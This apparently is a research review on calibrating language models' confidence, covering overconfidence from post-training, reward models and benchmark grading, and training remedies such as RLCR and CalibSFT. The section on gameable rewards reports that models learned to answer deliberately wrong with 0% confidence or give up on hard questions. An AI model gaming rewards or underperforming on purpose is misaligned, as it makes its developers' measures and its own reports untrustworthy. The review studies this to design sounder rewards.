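| Measure of confidence | Average of six models | Smallest gap | Largest gap | GPT-5.2 |
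|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Words | 26.8 | 2.5 | 46.1 | 22.2 |

The bias also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and exam questions without listed options, with average gaps of 7.5 to 19.6 points. It varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no bias on MMLU when it stated its confidence as a percentage or in words.

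The prompts also differed slightly in wording. Those that asked for a percentage or a word said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so some of the gap could come from the word "your" rather than from the answer's position in the conversation. The answer itself was identical in both versions, so the gap can't reflect its quality.

The models overrated both their own answers and the user's, but they overrated their own more, which accounts for the gap. Only one of the four options is correct, so the confidence a model gives them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message.

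It isn't clear that training causes this bias, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only post-trained models. A base model has no built-in distinction between its own messages and a user's, but researchers could give it a plain transcript with speakers labelled "Assistant" and "User", then repeat the test with the same transcript after each stage of training. If the base model already showed the gap, it might come from text written by people, who often defend what they have just said.

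A developer can reduce the bias without knowing its cause. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the model's answer into the user's message, the average calibration error for stated percentages fell from 0.61 to 0.43, which is still large.

### Do reward models prefer confident answers?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models, which score outputs during RLHF, rate confident answers higher regardless of quality. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the more confident version higher, even when the answer was poor.

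This preference could teach a language model to state high confidence, but only if its training outputs include confidence statements. Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B show how much this matters. In ordinary RLHF, the prompts didn't ask for confidence. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the same kind of reward model scored the results. Adding a model's accuracy to its expected calibration error gives its average stated confidence, provided it was overconfident at every level. On that assumption, their figures for direct answers imply these averages:

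| Test | Before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| Common misconceptions | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Professional knowledge | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Maths word problems | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Ordinary RLHF barely changed stated confidence, which was already very high. When the training prompts asked for confidence, the model apparently learned to claim near-certainty about everything. It got 10% of the maths problems right and had a calibration error of 0.90 on them, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B, the other model trained.

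Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. But Llama's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly because the model answered more questions correctly while its confidence stayed about the same. When it reasoned through the maths problems, its accuracy rose by 19 points and its calibration error fell by 18.

The strongest evidence that the reward model was responsible comes from an experiment in which Leng and colleagues retrained it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then repeated RLHF with the confidence requests. Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions was 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.22 with the original. But few answers in everyday conversations include a confidence score, and these experiments don't show how far the original reward model's preference for high scores extends to an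 assured tone.

### Does grading reward overconfidence?

Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages models to guess. Under the usual grading, a correct answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0. This is the RiskEval scoring described earlier with a penalty of zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday.

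"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so this incentive to guess can affect a model even if its training reward is different.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how accuracy scores can favor a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

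They also tested models with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered SimpleQA questions under rules equivalent to losing 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a mistake. Unlike the models in RiskEval, these abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

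Grading is a better explanation for why a model guesses than for why it states high confidence in the guess. A model could answer "September 30", add that it is 0.3% confident, and lose no points under the usual grading. The argument needs another step to explain high stated confidence. For example, confident wording might become a habit when a model never benefits from expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues didn't test this by training models that differed only in how they were graded.

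### Does RLVR make models too certain?

RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward, so a model can maximize its reward by always giving one correct answer. It gains nothing by keeping any probability on alternatives. This is harmless on problems the model has mastered, because a model that is always right should be certain, but it is a problem when the model is equally certain of wrong answers to new problems.

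Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested this in March 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training. They gave it further RLVR on maths problems. On one competition test, its average confidence according to token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to 0.98 during training. The table shows averages over five sets of maths problems:

| Measure | Before the extra RLVR | After it |
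|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with no request for confidence | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Token probabilities: calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token probabilities: overconfidence measure | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Token probabilities: AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence: calibration error | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence: overconfidence measure | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

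Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, but only one of their two overconfidence results supports this. Overconfidence rose when measured from token probabilities but fell when measured from stated confidence. Overall calibration error fell for both, though they point out that this can happen simply because accuracy improves.

The overconfidence measure is also hard to interpret. The published formula counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, so the result can never be larger than the overall calibration error. But for token probabilities after training, the reported overconfidence was 0.362 and the overall calibration error was 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew within those groups, but the model's total overconfidence may not have grown.

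Discrimination got worse on both measures, a finding that doesn't depend on the formula. After RLVR, stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their remedy, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and applies each reward only to its own part of the output. The target for confidence combines the result of the attempt with the success rate across eight attempts at the same problem. DCPO reduced the calibration error of stated confidence to 0.128 without lowering accuracy. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that discrimination worsened during training with DCPO and two similar methods, unless the model first had supervised training in calibration.

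### Is there a single effect of post-training?

The effect depends on what the training rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three training methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B, with the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The other two methods made confidence less reliable. They were GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Ma and colleagues used, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

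Supervised fine-tuning had an advantage here because the data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, which taught the model how often it was right. Imitating ordinary assistant replies may have the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues followed a Llama 3.1 8B model through four stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of answers the model was likely to give, and DPO then widened the most likely answer's lead over the others, even when that answer was wrong. Limiting that lead during DPO reduced errors made with near certainty by up to 35% in Mistral-7B.

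Changing only the reward can also change whether a model is overconfident after training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model was overconfident when trained with a reward for correctness alone, but well calibrated when trained with one based on the Brier score. Two other small models mostly followed the same pattern.

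The effect may even vary within a single answer. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that after supervised fine-tuning, confidence was most useful for deciding when to stop a chain of reasoning early. Reinforcement learning made it most useful for choosing between completed chains. That seems to conflict with the loss of discrimination Ma and colleagues found, although the two studies used confidence for different purposes.

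Tests of finished models also show that post-training doesn't always leave a model overconfident. The reasoning models in the life-expectancy test showed almost no overconfidence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident throughout *ConfidenceBench*. These results can't isolate the effect of RLVR or any other training stage.

### Does training make models underrate their opponents?

None of the training studies above tests whether training makes models overrate themselves or underrate their opponents. They measure a model's confidence in its own answers, or in answers presented as someone else's, but not its estimate of a rival's ability.

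These mechanisms give little reason to expect models to rate their rivals lower. A reward model that scores confident answers higher, a test that gives no credit for abstaining, and a reward for correct solutions all act on the model's own output. Each could raise the model's estimate of its chance of winning without changing its rating of an opponent. The ownership test also suggests this, since models were overconfident even in answers that appeared in the user's message. However, that test involved no opponent or contest.

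Some finished models mark down work labeled as a rival's, as GPT-5.5 did in experiments by Chae and colleagues. Training may have caused this, but a test of finished models can't show that it did.

Self-play, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself, is a more plausible cause because it involves an opponent. But two evenly matched copies each win half of their games on average, so if a model learned anything about its odds, it should learn that they are even. Training against a weak opponent could be riskier, since the model would nearly always win and might come to expect the same against everyone. This is speculation, and both kinds of training reward winning rather than accurate forecasting.

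A model could also underrate new rivals if it expects them to be as weak as the older systems in its training data. That error would come from outdated information rather than from a reward that trained the model to underrate others.

### A test that would separate the two

Researchers could use a model with a saved copy from each stage of training, like the Llama model that Huang and colleagues followed. Before taking a test with objective answers, each saved copy would predict its own score and the scores of an identical copy of itself, a named rival, and an average person from a defined group. The rival and people from that group would then take the same test.

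The placement formula from the first section combines errors about oneself and errors about a rival, so the results should report them separately. In this invented example, a positive error means that the estimate was too high:

| Stage and explanation | Error about itself | Error about the rival | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| After, if training inflates the model | +20 | 0 | 20 |
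| After, if training deflates the rival | +5 | −15 | 20 |
| After, if training raises every estimate | +20 | +20 | 0 |

Inflation and deflation produce the same overplacement in this example, and a general habit of stating high numbers produces none.

Researchers can check a model for bias without relying on its knowledge of rivals by asking it to predict its own score and an identical copy's. Both have the same expected score, so any consistent difference between the predictions is a mistake. Researchers could also describe the same opponent as "a copy of you" in some prompts and "another model" in others to measure the effect of the label.

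The named rivals should include one that appears in the training data and one released later. Half of the prompts would include recent scores for both the model and its rival. If the model underrated the newer rival only when it lacked those scores, outdated information would be the likely cause. If it still underrated the rival when given the scores, and did so more after post-training than before, that would be much better evidence of deflation.

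The model from each training stage should receive the same plain-text prompt, because base models can't use the chat format properly. Researchers could add the chat format later as a separate comparison, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. To test self-play, they would train two versions of the model from the same starting point for the same length of time, one against copies of itself and the other on similar problems without an opponent.

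Question difficulty needs particular care because post-training usually raises a model's score, making the same test easier for it. Moore and Healy found that, in people, easier tests reduce overestimation and increase overplacement. A trained model might therefore begin to place itself too high without any change in how it judges itself or others. To avoid this, researchers could choose questions at each stage that the model gets right about half the time, and report results for easy and hard questions separately.

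Four hundred questions would be enough for the experiment, because the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 5 points and the changes in the example are 15 points. A series of games could then test whether the model's predicted scores are consistent with the odds it gives itself against a live opponent.

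## Can training make a model's self-assessment accurate?

Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, but developers can make the reward also depend on the stated confidence. Damani's method uses such a reward for single answers, and later studies have tested other rewards, wider confidence ranges and long answers.

### A reward for being right and honest

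Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question and states its confidence, c. It then earns

correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong one earns −0.64.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

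p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Greater accuracy still increases this reward, from 0.36 at p = 60% to 0.49 at p = 70%.

A reward for calibration alone, −(c − correctness)², where c is the model's stated confidence, also favours honest confidence reports. But a model can earn the maximum reward of zero by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

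| Answer | Expected reward, calibration only | Expected reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of being right, stated as 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 60% chance, stated as 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 60% chance, stated as 100% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated as 0% | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and trained a separate classifier to predict when the RLVR model was right.

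| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It improved discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, more modestly. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The RLVR model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence.

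In RLCR, the model also reasons about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that step, the trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the step to the RLVR model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Which rewards can a model game?

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, published in July 2026, shows that models do exploit the loophole. When trained with a reward for calibration alone, Qwen2.5-3B got fewer than 0.1% of questions right on each of the four datasets.

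Adding a reward for correctness doesn't help if the penalty for miscalibration is too large. If the squared penalty is doubled, an honest answer earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.12 for trying, so it does better to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty of weight 1, giving up pays whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed:

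| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the model gave up more often on hard questions. But the formula doesn't predict every case. The doubled penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of maths problems, even the hard ones, and reduced it to almost zero on another.

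To avoid the loophole, a reward must be highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly, and the average reward for an honest answer must never fall as its chance of being right rises. RLCR meets both conditions, as does any version with a smaller squared penalty. The logarithmic version caused no visible gaming when the researchers cut its weight to about 0.19.

Rewards that meet these conditions can still punish errors in one direction more than the other. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right but states 70% or 30%. Under three of the rewards in the study, it would lose the following amounts compared with stating 50%:

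| Reward | Loss from stating 70% | Loss from stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.055 | 0.032 |

Any error left after training should lean towards overconfidence with the first reward and towards underconfidence with the third. The results mostly followed this order, but only in relative terms, since both RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models on one set of maths problems.

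The hybrid also reduced accuracy on the easy problems in DeepMath, a harder maths dataset, from 53% to 33%. This may be because it rewards uncertain answers so little. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.09 under the hybrid and 0.16 under RLCR.

### Why start with a wider range of confidence?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, found that before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers.

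Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and states its confidence as either 95% or 40%. If it states 40% in only 2 of 100 attempts, the paper's formula implies that the training signal towards 40% is about 13 times weaker than if it stated each number half the time. A model can then lower its average confidence without learning which answers are less likely to be right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

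The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target across all 50 is still 40%, which matches the success rate.

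The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target, because 61% of the original targets are exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all the examples but copies the reasoning only from correct ones.

They tested CalibSFT with RLCR and four other confidence-training methods on eight maths benchmarks and eight general ones. All training used maths problems. The last two rows average the five methods:

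| Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Confidence training alone | 65.0% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 43.8% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT, then confidence training | 66.2% | 0.85 | 0.13 | 45.2% | 0.70 | 0.18 |

All five methods had better calibration and discrimination on both groups of benchmarks when training started with CalibSFT. Accuracy also rose by 1.2 points in maths and 1.5 points on the general benchmarks. CalibSFT alone reduced calibration error on the general benchmarks but made discrimination worse, so reinforcement learning was still needed.

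In an earlier attempt at supervised preparation, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before training it on maths using reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The preparation improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

### Can a model rate each sentence of a long answer?

A single confidence score gives little information about a paragraph that mixes true and false claims. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to follow each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. One version used GRPO, with a logarithmic reward for matching the score to a fact-checker's rating. Another used DPO, with pairs of answers that were identical except for their scores, which were right in only one of the two.

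The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it rated sentences in fixed answers. The training data came from WildHallu, which covers topics from real chatbot conversations. Bios consists of biographies. Calibration error is a version of ECE that allows for partly correct sentences. Rank correlation measures discrimination, and a value of 1 means that confidence and factual accuracy rank the sentences in the same order.

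| Model | WildHallu: calibration error | Rank correlation | Bios: calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The original model was fairly well calibrated on WildHallu, but its confidence scores barely distinguished correct sentences from incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to rank sentences by how likely they were to be correct, and reinforcement learning also corrected the scores themselves.

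When the models wrote their own answers, average factual accuracy was 0.72 before training, 0.73 with GRPO and 0.74 with DPO, and the answers stayed about the same length. A logarithmic reward can encourage a model to write false sentences and rate them 0, but these results showed no sign of that. The GRPO reward also included a small bonus for factual accuracy, which may have helped.

Individual scores can still mislead. In one example, the DPO model gave a score of 2 to a false claim that doctors treat stiff person syndrome with antibiotics. But it gave an 8 to another false claim, that a US Supreme Court ruling had transferred the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisers.

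### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Improvements in calibration usually carry over to unfamiliar datasets, but less fully. A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on the six others. Damani and colleagues also summed the model's confidence in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, as the summed win probabilities were in debates.

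LoVeC's training on long answers also improved its confidence estimates on short trivia questions, where the DPO version had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.07. A method trained on trivia, with about 30 times as many examples, did better, at 0.86 and 0.02. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains confidence both before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on science and trivia questions after training on maths.

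Other results are less encouraging. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that calibration under one standard training method collapsed when a model trained to use tools answered chemistry questions. Later training could also damage a model's calibration while preserving its abilities. Using a separate model to estimate confidence may help, but *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that such an estimator transferred less consistently to later versions of models trained with RLCR. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from transferring estimators based on a model's internal patterns between factual recall, logic and maths.

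Gains may also not carry over to a different kind of judgment. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B either to state their confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. On grade-school maths, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy across the training subjects hardly changed. But training on one task didn't reliably improve the other, while training on both brought broader gains. A model trained to judge single answers may therefore need separate training to compare itself with a rival.

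Hathidara's agents learned to predict which long tasks they would fail, but they did not clearly learn to predict which attempts at the same task would succeed.

### Has anyone trained models to forecast contests?

No published study appears to have trained a model to state its own chance of winning, or to rate opponents, and then tested whether those estimates were calibrated. The debates in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) would be an obvious test.

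Some studies have trained part of the skill of self-assessment. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to forecast real events, with the negative Brier score as the reward, but the agents don't take part in those events. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) trained a model on win rates calculated by the Go program KataGo. The researchers checked only whether the model's predictions were on the right side of 50%, partly because small changes in the score can greatly change KataGo's estimates. Those estimates also assume much stronger play than the model's.

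The closest study of opponents is Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to estimate the probability of a computer opponent's next move from the history of play. The game was repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places, and some opponents adapted to the other player's past moves.

When the prompt described the type of opponent, training cut the mean squared error of the model's move predictions from 0.081 to 0.010. Always guessing 50% would give an error of 0.059. In a later test, removing the description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training, with the description omitted from half of the examples, reduced the error on prompts without it from 0.049 to 0.034, but predictions of the simplest adaptive opponent got worse. These results cover predictions of moves, not of who will win.

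### Why are contests harder?

A model's chance of answering a trivia question correctly changes only if the model or the prompt does, but its chance of winning a game also depends on the opponent. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 70% chance of beating an opponent, which then improves until the two are evenly matched. If the model keeps its estimate, it is now overconfident by 20 percentage points, although its own play hasn't changed. Its expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.29, while updating the estimate to 50% would lower the error to 0.25.

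Even without such a change, a model's results against one opponent may be a poor guide to its results against the next. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game, the model Luna developed a handbook of advice over 24 training games against a single computer opponent. It lost the first four games and won the other 20. With the same handbook, it then won only 23 of 80 games against eight language models. If it had learned from those 20 wins to expect certain victory, it would have been 71 percentage points too confident. With a handbook developed against a different computer opponent, Luna won 63 of the 80 games.

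Training a model only against copies of itself wouldn't make its self-assessment accurate, because it could be well calibrated by always stating a 50% chance of winning, without learning anything about other rivals.

The reward may also need to change if the game allows draws. Without draws, RLCR would still discourage deliberate losses, since a model with probability p of winning earns p² on average if it forecasts honestly, while a deliberate loss earns 0. But if a draw counts as half a win, a certain draw, forecast correctly, earns 0.5, while an even chance of winning or losing earns only 0.25 on average, although both have the same expected game score. The model would learn to prefer safe draws. Developers could avoid this by applying the calibration reward only to the forecast and the reward for winning only to the moves, much as DCPO separates confidence from answers.

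A forecaster also needs enough information to notice that an opponent has changed. Developers could train it against many opponents, include recent results in some prompts, and test it on opponents that are new to it or have since improved. The hide-and-seek results suggest that models can use a description of an opponent much more easily than they can work out from play what the opponent is like. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs about its next move, it made the best choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%.
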